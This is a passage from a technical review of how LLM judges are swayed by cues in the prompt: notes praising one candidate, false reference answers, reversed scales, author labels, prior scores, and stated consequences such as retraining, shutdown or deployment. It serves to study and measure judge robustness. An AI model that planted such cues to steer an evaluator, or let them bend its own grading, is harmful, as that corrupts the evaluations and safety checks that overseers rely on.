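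The worked figures come from code generation and two small open models from Alibaba. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose correctly in 60.99% of pairs when A was right and 44.27% when B was right. One note said that A "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" and that B was hesitant and somewhat negative. With it, the figures became 92.56% and 8.44%. Discrimination (the average of the two accuracies) and pull towards A (half the difference) show what happened:

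| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | A right | B right | Discrimination | Pull towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 60.99% | 44.27% | 52.63% | 8.36 points |
| A confident, B hesitant | 92.56% | 8.44% | 50.50% | 42.06 points |

The 8.36-point gap without a note is an order effect, and the note widened it by 33.7 points. In a test that used only pairs where A was right, the note would have appeared to improve accuracy by 32 points. But the judge's accuracy was close to chance even without the note, so there was very little accuracy above chance for the note to reduce.

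Qwen3-4B is a better judge, and it gives a clearer example of a note that changes the preference but not the ability:

| Qwen3-4B | A right | B right | Discrimination | Pull towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.50% | 75.41% | 71.46% | −3.96 points |
| A "refined", B an unrefined draft | 76.72% | 65.49% | 71.11% | +5.62 points |

The judge went from leaning towards B to leaning towards A, while its discrimination fell by only a third of a point. The next table applies the same calculation to all 11 notes. Each change in pull is measured from the same judge's result without a note, which removes that judge's ordinary order effect.

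| What the note said about A | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: discrimination | Change in pull | Qwen3-4B: discrimination | Change in pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, constructive tone | 50.5% | +33.7 | 71.6% | +8.7 |
| Refined for clarity and correctness | 51.9% | +26.7 | 71.1% | +9.6 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 51.0% | +18.8 | 71.7% | +4.0 |
| Gives step-by-step reasoning | 52.7% | +12.7 | 72.1% | +6.3 |
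| Comes from a well-known model | 52.4% | +5.4 | 72.9% | +1.1 |
| Comes from the judge's own model family | 54.9% | +0.3 | 70.7% | +0.7 |
| 90% of developers preferred its style | 52.7% | −2.8 | 68.6% | −3.4 |
| Has rich formatting and trivia | 52.6% | −6.3 | 71.9% | −4.0 |
| Focuses on the final answer | 52.7% | −11.9 | 71.4% | +1.0 |
| Belongs to "minority groups" | 53.1% | −13.3 | 72.2% | −2.9 |
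| Long and highly detailed | 51.2% | −29.2 | 68.9% | −7.4 |

Several notes that seemed to favor A made the judges less likely to choose it. When a note called A long and highly detailed, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy fell to 30.36% where A was right and rose to 72.07% where B was right. The claim that 90% of developers had preferred A's style also shifted both judges slightly away from A, although a similar statistic shifted most judges towards the answer it named in the 2023 CoBBLEr tests. Experimenters therefore need to measure which way a cue shifts judgments, because they cannot infer this from the answer it seems to favor.

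Changes of less than about 3 points in the table could be chance, given the number of pairs. Qwen3-4B's accuracies also cover only the 48.9% of code-generation items on which it gave a usable verdict. It often failed to give one because it kept writing until it ran out of space. A note could also have changed its accuracy by changing which items it finished. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B answered 99.1% of the items.

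Some notes also reduced discrimination in the other tasks. The note about tone lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's discrimination in code repair from 58.3% to 52.8%. In unit test generation, the claim about developers' preferences lowered Qwen3-4B's discrimination from 64.8% to 58.8%, though only about 340 of the 840 items produced a verdict.

Calling A "refined" affected Qwen3-4B's judgments most on the pairs that the benchmark labels hard, where the model had less evidence of its own. The label added 2.9 points of pull on easy code-generation pairs, 8.4 on medium ones and 14.6 on hard ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the note about tone added more pull on easy pairs (37.0 points) than on hard ones (31.2). The difficulty labels reflect how often strong judges answer correctly, and this much weaker judge had a discrimination of only 57% even on the easy pairs.

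When run twice on each code-generation item without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict both times on 58.6% of items. With the note about tone, this rose to 86.1%, but the model's accuracy on items where B was right fell to 8.44%. A judge that ignored the code and picked A at random 92% of the time would agree with itself on about 85% of items, so a developer who checked only the repeat runs would have wrongly concluded that the note made the judge more dependable.

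### A problem with the GPT results

Zhao and colleagues also report results for a judge they call "GPT", without giving its version. Its accuracies by difficulty equal those of Qwen3-4B plus a constant for each column, with a ceiling of 97.50%. Some of the code-generation figures show the pattern:

| Note about A | Qwen3-4B, hard | GPT, hard | Difference | Qwen3-4B, easy | GPT, easy | Difference |
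|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.89 | 60.24 | 20.35 | 91.23 | 96.85 | 5.62 |
| 90% of developers preferred it | 30.11 | 50.46 | 20.35 | 88.13 | 93.75 | 5.62 |
| Long and highly detailed | 25.40 | 45.75 | 20.35 | 83.46 | 89.08 | 5.62 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 40.88 | 61.23 | 20.35 | 92.64 | 97.50 | 4.86 |

In the last row, adding 5.62 to the easy figure would give 98.26, above the ceiling. The rule holds for all 108 accuracies by difficulty (three tasks, three levels and 12 conditions). The overall accuracies for each task also differ from Qwen3-4B's by a constant. Separate measurements of two models would not differ by the same amount, to two decimal places, under every note.

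These rows therefore cannot be used as evidence about any GPT model. Even if they were sound, they would provide little evidence about pull, because they cover only cases where A is right. The paper bases its claim that the same weakness affects widely used closed models on these rows. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's figures do not track Qwen3-4B's in this way, but the problem is a good reason to repeat the experiment before relying heavily on any of its numbers.

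### What planted cues can and cannot establish

Only the cue changes between runs, so a large, consistent difference in accuracy shows that the cue had an effect, and gives its direction and size for that judge on those items. Random variation between runs is a poor explanation for accuracy that rises by 32 points when A is right and falls by 36 when B is right.

Most of Zhao and colleagues' notes both praise A and disparage B, so the effect could come from either the praise or the disparagement. They did not test a neutral note or one that favoured B, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from adding any note at all, or whether praising the second candidate would have a different effect.

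Neither experiment measures how often such cues occur in practice. A judging prompt might include the name of the model that wrote an answer or a note that one version is a revision of another, but a remark about a program's confident tone is less likely. Comments inside code are common, though few contain the phrase "correct code". The overall loss of accuracy depends as much on the frequency of these cues as on the size of their effect. If 2% of judging prompts contained a note favouring the wrong candidate, and the note cut accuracy by 36 points, the loss over all prompts would be about 0.7 points. If an automatic process added the note to every prompt, the loss could be the full 36 points wherever the note favoured the wrong candidate.

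### Tests on stronger models

*CodeJudgeBench*, the closest further study, tested 26 judges, including reasoning models. Reasoning made judges more accurate, and small reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B could outperform much larger models of up to 70 billion parameters that did not reason before answering. But all 26 judges were sensitive to changes such as the order of the candidates, the names of variables and misleading comments, including cues that Moon and colleagues had used.

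Renaming variables also affects some stronger models when they are not judging. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models can work out what short programs do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.24% on the original programs. With the variables renamed, GPT-5.2 fell to 75.75%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.37%. Two models with the same accuracy on the original programs may therefore respond very differently to the same cue. The result is relevant to code judges because they have to understand what a program does before they can say whether it is correct.

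Farrag tested more recent judges, collecting answers in November 2026 from six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked for a verdict alone, the models accepted 1.0% of buggy programs. GPT-4o accepted about 40% of the incorrect programs in Moon and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the programs were different.

Farrag added genuine evidence rather than misleading cues, giving judges the results of running the task's own examples. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts and propose fixes, this evidence lowered wrongful rejections by 1.5 points and wrongful acceptances by 0.5. Farrag also cites a 2026 experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two judges that all tests had passed had no significant effect on their verdicts. This suggests that some judges can disregard a bare claim of success, but it does not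 show how they would respond to a note that calls one of two candidates "refined".

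## Experiments with wrong reference answers and altered scoring rules

A judge should ignore a note that calls one program "refined", but it should use the reference answer and the scoring rules. If an experimenter replaces the reference with a wrong answer, the judge cannot both follow its instructions and rely on what it learned in training. Altered scoring rules, such as a scale on which 1 is the top mark, show whether the judge applies the rules as written or scores by the usual conventions.

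### How the swapped-reference experiment works

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took about 3,450 questions with short factual answers from four datasets. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The dataset's reference answer is Shere Khan, and the researchers swapped it for Bing Russell, the answer to some other question. A language model then wrote one candidate for each name, which gives four combinations:

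| Reference shown to the judge | Candidate names | Verdict counted as right | Is the candidate true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | Yes |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | No |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | No |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | Yes |

The gold label for each candidate is based on whether it agrees with the reference, even if the reference is false. Accuracy is averaged over the two candidates for each reference, and the drop is accuracy with the original reference minus accuracy with the swapped one. A judge that ignored the reference and always graded by the true answer would score 100% with the original and 0% with the swap. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50% with both.

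The researchers used two main kinds of swap. For a random swap, they took another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable mistake. For a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, the random swap replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the plausible swap replaced him with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The researchers kept only swaps that contradicted the judges' own answers and checked the results by hand.

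### How far each judge's accuracy fell

The 13 judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, ran at temperature zero with the grading prompt from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual questions. In the random-swap test, every judge scored at least 92% on every dataset when given the original references. The table shows how many percentage points each judge lost when given the swapped references. "Think" marks the reasoning versions of Qwen-3.

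| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 13.2 |
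| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 11.2 | 24.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Lee and colleagues write that all the judges show substantial drops, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. Plausible swaps had much smaller effects than random ones. With plausible swaps, every judge had its largest drop on SciQ, a set of science questions, and most judges lost less than 6 points on the other three datasets.

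Similar drops in accuracy can come from different mistakes. With random swaps on NQ-Open, GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of the candidates that matched the false reference and rejected 91.7% of the true answers that contradicted it, so it rejected most answers of both kinds. On SciQ, Qwen-3-4B-think accepted 92.7% of the candidates that matched the false reference and rejected only 24.0% of the true answers, so it usually accepted both. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on SciQ fell to 36.2%, which is lower than it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

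### Evidence that judges fall back on what they know

Several results suggest that the judges override a reference when it contradicts their firm knowledge. Drops were larger when the new reference was a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was an obscure one, because a judge has more information with which to rule out a famous person. Drops were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, about which a model's knowledge is less certain.

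In another test, Lee and colleagues kept only questions on which the judge's answer differed from the dataset's, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. Accuracy on NQ-Open was then almost the same with the original and swapped references. They conclude that judges can follow the grading instructions when the reference agrees with the model's internal knowledge.

However, the original reference contradicted the judge's answer on all of these questions. A judge that always preferred its own answer would have done much worse with the original reference, but these judges did not. Perhaps their knowledge was weak on questions they had got wrong. Some of the disagreements were also slight, such as one of GPT-4o's in which the two answers were "separationism" and "secularism". Judges therefore seem to override a reference when they are confident, not whenever they disagree with it.

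### Prompts that failed to fix the problem

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. A direct instruction told it to grade only by the reference, even if the reference differed from its own knowledge. Worked examples showed it accepting answers that matched swapped references. The other two changes asked for written reasoning before the verdict, one of them with a majority vote over several attempts. The table shows the drops with random swaps.

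| Prompt | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Direct instruction | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Written reasoning | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 |
| Reasoning and majority vote | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 |

The direct instruction helped most consistently but still left drops of 18 to 34 points. Written reasoning made the problem worse on three datasets. It helped when the swaps were plausible, reducing the drop from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA and from 8.4 to 2.1 on FreshQA, though a drop of 17.8 points remained on SciQ.

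The researchers read 50 cases in which randomly swapping the reference and having the judge write out its reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge had overruled the reference. On the Mowgli question, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then rejected the candidate that matched the reference. The researchers chose only cases that had gone wrong, so this sample can't show how often reasoning has that effect.

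Models trained to reason did better than GPT-4o did when prompted to reason. On SciQ, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points when the reference answers were randomly swapped, while its reasoning version lost 13.8. Nobody has shown whether the prompts that failed on GPT-4o would work on models trained to reason.

### Is it a mistake to ignore a false reference?

A judge that refuses to accept Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is right about the book, but the experiment marks it wrong because the reference sets the gold label. If the truth set the label instead, GPT-5's accuracy with random swaps on NQ-Open would fall from 95.7% to about 4% and GPT-4o's from about 59% to about 41%, reversing the order of the judges. GPT-5 does so well in the experiment because it almost always accepts a false answer that matches the reference.

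A developer who supplies a reference usually wants to know whether the candidate answer agrees with it. The reference may record a fact that changed after the judge was trained, or it may come from a deliberately fictional dataset. When the judge and the reference disagree, whether the judge should rely on its own knowledge depends on which of the two is more often right. Suppose a judge disagrees with 100 references, of which 90 are right, and the judge is right about the other 10. If it always relies on its own knowledge, it will grade 10 cases correctly and 90 wrongly. If only 10 of the references were right and the judge were right about the other 90, the same habit would produce 90 correct grades.

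The swap experiment cannot show which is more common in practice, because its references were deliberately false. Other work gives examples of both. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge answered each question itself and then used its answer as the reference. Its grading improved on questions it had answered correctly and got worse on those it had not, since it could penalise a correct answer for differing from its own wrong one.

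Judges can also make errors by following the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that human annotators considered factually correct but reference-based labels marked incorrect. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. In a set of 624 answers, reference-based grading was wrongly strict 66 times and wrongly lenient 5 times. Most strict errors came from incomplete references.

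A judge's own knowledge can also conflict with the reference in ordinary use. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash by hand and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the candidate explained that the two characters have no names. The judge accepted this from its own knowledge, although the reference answered a different reading of the question. The verdict was arguably reasonable, but it did not follow the reference.

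A developer also can't rely on the judge to catch mistakes in a reference list. Real mistakes are more likely to resemble the plausible swapped-in answers than the random ones, and most judges graded according to the plausible ones. On NQ-Open, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98.4% of the false candidate answers that matched a plausible false reference.

### Reversing the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scoring scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, but kept the criteria the same. They converted each reversed score s back to the normal scale as 6 − s, or 11 − s on a ten-point scale. A judge that follows the rules gives an excellent answer 5 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed scale, which converts to 5. If a judge instead gives the answer 5 on both scales out of habit, its reversed score converts to 1.

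Each judge also scored everything a second time on the normal scale. The deficit is the agreement between the two normal runs minus the agreement between the normal and reversed runs. The table shows the deficit in percentage points for all seven judges, which date from 2024 to 2026.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench (1–10) | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
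| gpt-oss-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

On SummEval, a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score on the normal and reversed scales 80.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time. But Gemma repeated its normal-scale scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 86.2%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered Gemma's consistency by 16.9 percentage points, about four times as much as GPT-5.4's 4.3. These drops can be compared only within the same benchmark.

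Some of the small differences may be due to chance. The agreement rates of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench and RewardBench are consistent with samples of only about 60 responses, where one changed score would shift the rate by 1.7 percentage points.

These deficits measure stability, not accuracy. For the four open-weight judges, Kim and colleagues also compared the average of one normal and one reversed score with the average of two normal scores and with the average of two reversed scores. The difference between the two comparisons shows how the reversed scale performed relative to the normal one. On the three benchmarks with a labelled winner in each pair, reversal changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +2.7 points. The largest change was a gain for Gemma on RewardBench, where its deficit was 22.2 points. Many individual scores can change without changing the winner, because the winner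 depends only on which response scores higher.

### The order of the rules, the score labels and scored references

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) measured the stability and accuracy of five judges that scored answers from 1 to 5 on four datasets. The standard prompt described the scores in ascending order and had no reference answer. The researchers put the descriptions in descending or random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals.

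The next table gives results for the BiGGen Bench dataset, which has human scores. "Changed" is the share of scores that differed from those under the standard prompt. The correlation (Spearman's ρ) measures how closely the judge's ranking of the answers matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Scoring rules | GPT-4o: changed | Correlation | Qwen3-8B: changed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
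| Standard | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| Descending order | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

The other three judges, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, changed between 19.5% and 31.0% of their scores on this dataset. Descending order changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, but their correlation with human scores rose slightly. On Vicuna Bench, where the comparison scores came from GPT-4.1 rather than humans, random order lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation with them from 0.664 to 0.514.

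Li and colleagues did not subtract ordinary noise, which could account for much of GPT-4o's figures if that noise was as large as Yorke found for GPT-4.1. Correlation is also an incomplete measure of accuracy, because a new prompt that lowered every score by one point would leave the ranking and the correlation unchanged.

In the last part of the study, the researchers added a reference answer labelled with its score. With a reference labelled 5, GPT-4o changed 45.5% of its BiGGen scores and the other judges changed 35% to 39%. This reference also gave the best or nearly the best correlation with human scores, so here too a large change in scores did not mean lower accuracy. With references labelled 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the candidate answer a score close to the reference's.

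This part of the study does not isolate the effect of the label. The standard prompt had no reference, so adding one also changed the information available to the judge. The references labelled 1 to 4 also differed in content, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had written them to deserve those scores. A cleaner test would attach different scores to the same reference text. Showing the judge an earlier score for the candidate is a separate kind of cue.

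### Changes to the scale in newer models

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score news sentences, film reviews and online comments rather than the outputs of other models. They changed one feature of the scale at a time, such as the number of points or the use of negative numbers. Each kind of change moved 18% to 20% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds of the scale, a figure that includes ordinary noise. Adding detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference.

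The effect was largest for toxicity, where 29% to 40% of comments moved. On scales with negative numbers, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although it was the midpoint. A mildly toxic comment could then get a small positive score and fall in the top third. These main results measure only stability, but *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales by their agreement with human scores and found the closest match on a scale of 0 to 5, ahead of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100.

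## Tests of whether irrelevant context changes the verdict

Researchers test whether irrelevant context affects a judge by giving it the same candidates twice, changing one fact that has no bearing on quality, and checking whether the verdict changes. Like changing the scoring scale, this can show that a judge is unstable without showing which of its verdicts is right. The test needs no gold label, so it works for short stories and long explanations, where nobody has established which candidate is better.

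### What a changed verdict proves

Suppose a judge prefers story A when a note says that A dates from 2025 and B from 1950, but prefers B when the dates are swapped. The stories are the same, so at least one of the verdicts is wrong.

The number of changed verdicts sets a minimum for the number of errors. If one story in every pair is better, each pair with a changed verdict has exactly one wrong verdict. A judge that changes its verdict on 30% of pairs is therefore wrong in at least 15% of its verdicts, counting both versions of the prompt. The true error rate could be much higher, because stable verdicts can be wrong too. The test also can't show which of the two verdicts was wrong, or whether the judge would have done better with no dates.

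Whether the fact is irrelevant is sometimes debatable. A medical explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge that cannot check every claim has some reason to distrust it. The date is much weaker evidence of the quality of a ghost story.

### Labels about dates and authors

In a February 2026 paper, Marioriyad and colleagues tested six judges from 2024 and 2025 on 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of answers to questions on Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Besides the labels that dated a text to 2025 or 1950, they used invented labels that described the author as human or AI, educated or uneducated, old or young, male or female, and Black or white. They put the labels below the two texts and swapped the labels while keeping the texts in the same order. The judges ran at temperature zero.

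The table gives the verdict shift on the stories, in percentage points. The shift is how much more often the judge chose the first story when it had the first label in the column heading than when it had the second.

| Judge | New or old | Human or AI | Educated or uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
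| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |

All 18 shifts are towards the new, human or educated label. No judge was the most or least sensitive to every label. Dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 points on explanations and 16 points on stories. In a further test on the explanations, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was attributed to "a human expert in the field" and the second to an unknown source. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer 44% of the time.

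Labels for the author's gender had the same form as the others but shifted verdicts by only −6 to +4 points, in no consistent direction. This rough control suggests that the large shifts came from the content of the other labels, not just from adding a sentence about the author.

Each of these shifts is a difference between two rates, so it gives only the minimum share of verdicts that flipped. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o's 30-point shift on the explanations came from choosing the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it was labeled new and in 42 when it was labeled old. At least 30 verdicts must have flipped, and exactly 30 did if every flip followed the "new" label. But the rates would be the same if 58 verdicts had followed the "new" label and 28 had followed the "old" one, for a total of 86 flips.

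Small net shifts are the hardest to interpret without knowing how many verdicts flipped each way. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 7-point shift for human authorship could be 7 flips one way and none the other, which would be unlikely by chance, or 12 one way and 5 the other, which could easily happen by chance. The researchers did not repeat identical prompts to measure the noise. They also report no verdicts without labels, so it is unclear whether "new" helped a story or "old" hurt it.

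### A note about what the verdict will lead to

In *Context Over Content* (April 2026), Gupta, Nair and colleagues tested whether judges become more lenient when told that their verdicts will affect the model they are grading. The researchers collected 1,520 answers to prompts from three benchmarks and had three judges label each answer safe or unsafe. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

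The baseline system instruction said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. The other three versions each added one consequence: retraining for low scores, permanent shutdown for low scores, or deployment to millions of users for high scores. Across the four versions, the three judges made 18,240 judgments.

The researchers expected the first two notes to make the judges more lenient and the deployment note to make them stricter, but they report more leniency with all three. The largest shift they highlight came from DeepSeek-R1 on borderline answers, such as a description of dangerous household mixtures that leaves out the safety advice. It called 33.1% of these answers unsafe at baseline and 23.3% with the deployment note, a drop of 9.8 percentage points.

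The average shifts are smaller than the paper's summary table suggests. Each average should cover eight results, one for each of four kinds of answer on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. The detailed results in the appendix give these averages, in percentage points:

| Judge | Retraining: summary | Retraining: recomputed | Shutdown: summary | Shutdown: recomputed | Deployment: summary | Deployment: recomputed |
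|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.5 | −1.3 | −3.0 | −1.2 | −2.7 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −3.1 | −2.6 | −2.2 | −1.7 | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.3 | −2.6 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −3.5 | −2.4 |

The summary figures for Qwen2.5-72B match its averages on HarmBench alone. On WildGuard, it became slightly stricter with the notes about shutdown and deployment.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that the shift toward leniency is too consistent to be chance, because they count 58 of the 72 results on these two benchmarks as lenient. But their count includes results with no change. In the appendix, 46 results are more lenient, 16 are stricter and 10 are unchanged. Six of the ten unchanged are for refusals that Qwen never called unsafe, even at baseline, so it had no room to become more lenient.

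The 72 results are not independent either, because the researchers compared all three notes with the same baseline run. If that run happened to be a little strict, all three notes would appear to cause leniency. Averaging the three notes leaves 24 results, of which 17 are more lenient, 5 are stricter and 2 are unchanged. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time if the 24 were independent. Some of the leniency is therefore probably real, but it averages only about 1.6 points.

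DeepSeek-R1's shift of −9.8 points is less certain. The model ran at temperature 0.6, so some of its verdicts would have changed even with the same prompt, and the researchers did not repeat its baseline to measure how many. The shift is also the most extreme of the 72 results, and the most extreme result in a large set is usually partly due to chance.

Even where the leniency is real, the experiment cannot show that the stated consequences caused it, because no version added a neutral sentence of similar length. The notes also began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the judge as taking part in a safety programme, a safety audit or a deployment decision, none of which the baseline mentioned. Qwen called 10.0% of the acceptable HarmBench answers unsafe at baseline and 7.3% with each of the three notes, as one would expect if it was reacting to the extra text in general rather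 than to a particular consequence.

Leniency can also improve accuracy, as when a judge stops calling a safe answer unsafe. The next table shows the changes averaged over all three judges, all three notes and both safety benchmarks.

| Kind of answer | Correct verdict | Change in "unsafe" verdicts | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and within policy | Safe | −0.9 points | +0.9 points |
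| Refusal | Safe | −0.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Openly harmful | Unsafe | −1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| Borderline | Debatable | −3.6 points | Unclear |

On the three kinds of answer with a clear correct verdict, the gains and losses nearly cancel out, and accuracy falls by about 0.1 points on average. Most of the leniency occurs on borderline answers, which Gupta and colleagues describe as ambiguous. A safety team might still care about the 1.5 points, since missing a harmful answer is usually worse than flagging a safe one.

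On the third benchmark, MT-Bench, which consists of ordinary questions, the notes sometimes made judges stricter. DeepSeek-V3 called 55.0% of refusals unsafe at baseline and 66.3% with the note about shutdown. A refusal to answer an ordinary question is not dangerous, so the judge may have been using "unsafe" to mean "unhelpful".

### Other irrelevant details in safety judging

The official details that Weng and colleagues added to a safety policy mostly moved verdicts the other way, towards "unsafe". The table gives the counts for each judge, out of 200 records of an agent's actions:

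| Judge | Changed to "unsafe" | Changed to "safe" | Share changed | Share changed on identical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 16 | 5 | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 | 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2 | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The details changed DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts no more often than its ordinary noise did. But nine of the ten changes were towards "unsafe", a more one-sided split than random noise would usually produce. Together with the results from Gupta and colleagues, this suggests that extra official-sounding text may make safety judges stricter or more lenient, depending on what it says, where it appears and which model is judging.

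Purely distracting content had little effect on overall performance in one test. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether users' requests were safe. One set of 194 requests used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, which the judges were unlikely to know about. The judge saw the request alone, with an explanation of the unfamiliar term, or with an explanation that belonged to a different request.

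The correct explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses unsafe requests or flags safe ones. The irrelevant explanations caused no notable drop, although some individual verdicts changed. Judges that changed more verdicts after a relevant explanation also tended to change more after an irrelevant one, so a judge that resists distraction may make less use of helpful information.

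The difference from the label experiment may arise because the definition of an unrelated slang word gives a judge no reason to prefer either verdict, whereas the label "uneducated" suggests which story to reject.

### An earlier score in the prompt

Psychologists call it anchoring when a number that people have just seen pulls their estimates toward it. In a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations at 25% after a wheel of fortune stopped at 10, and at 45% after it stopped at 65. Judge models often see earlier scores when a system sends work back for revision and keeps the history in the prompt.

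Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of such scores on eight models. The paper dates from August 2026, but the models are older. GPT-5.2 wrote one answer for each of 20 tasks, which covered summaries, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, under three conditions:

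- **No history.** The prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring rules.
- **Revision.** The prompt also said that the answer was a revision.
- **Earlier score.** The prompt said that the answer was a revision and added an attempt number and a "prior score".

The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the answer, but the judges were not told this. Each judge scored each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score.

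The table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's d is the average change divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
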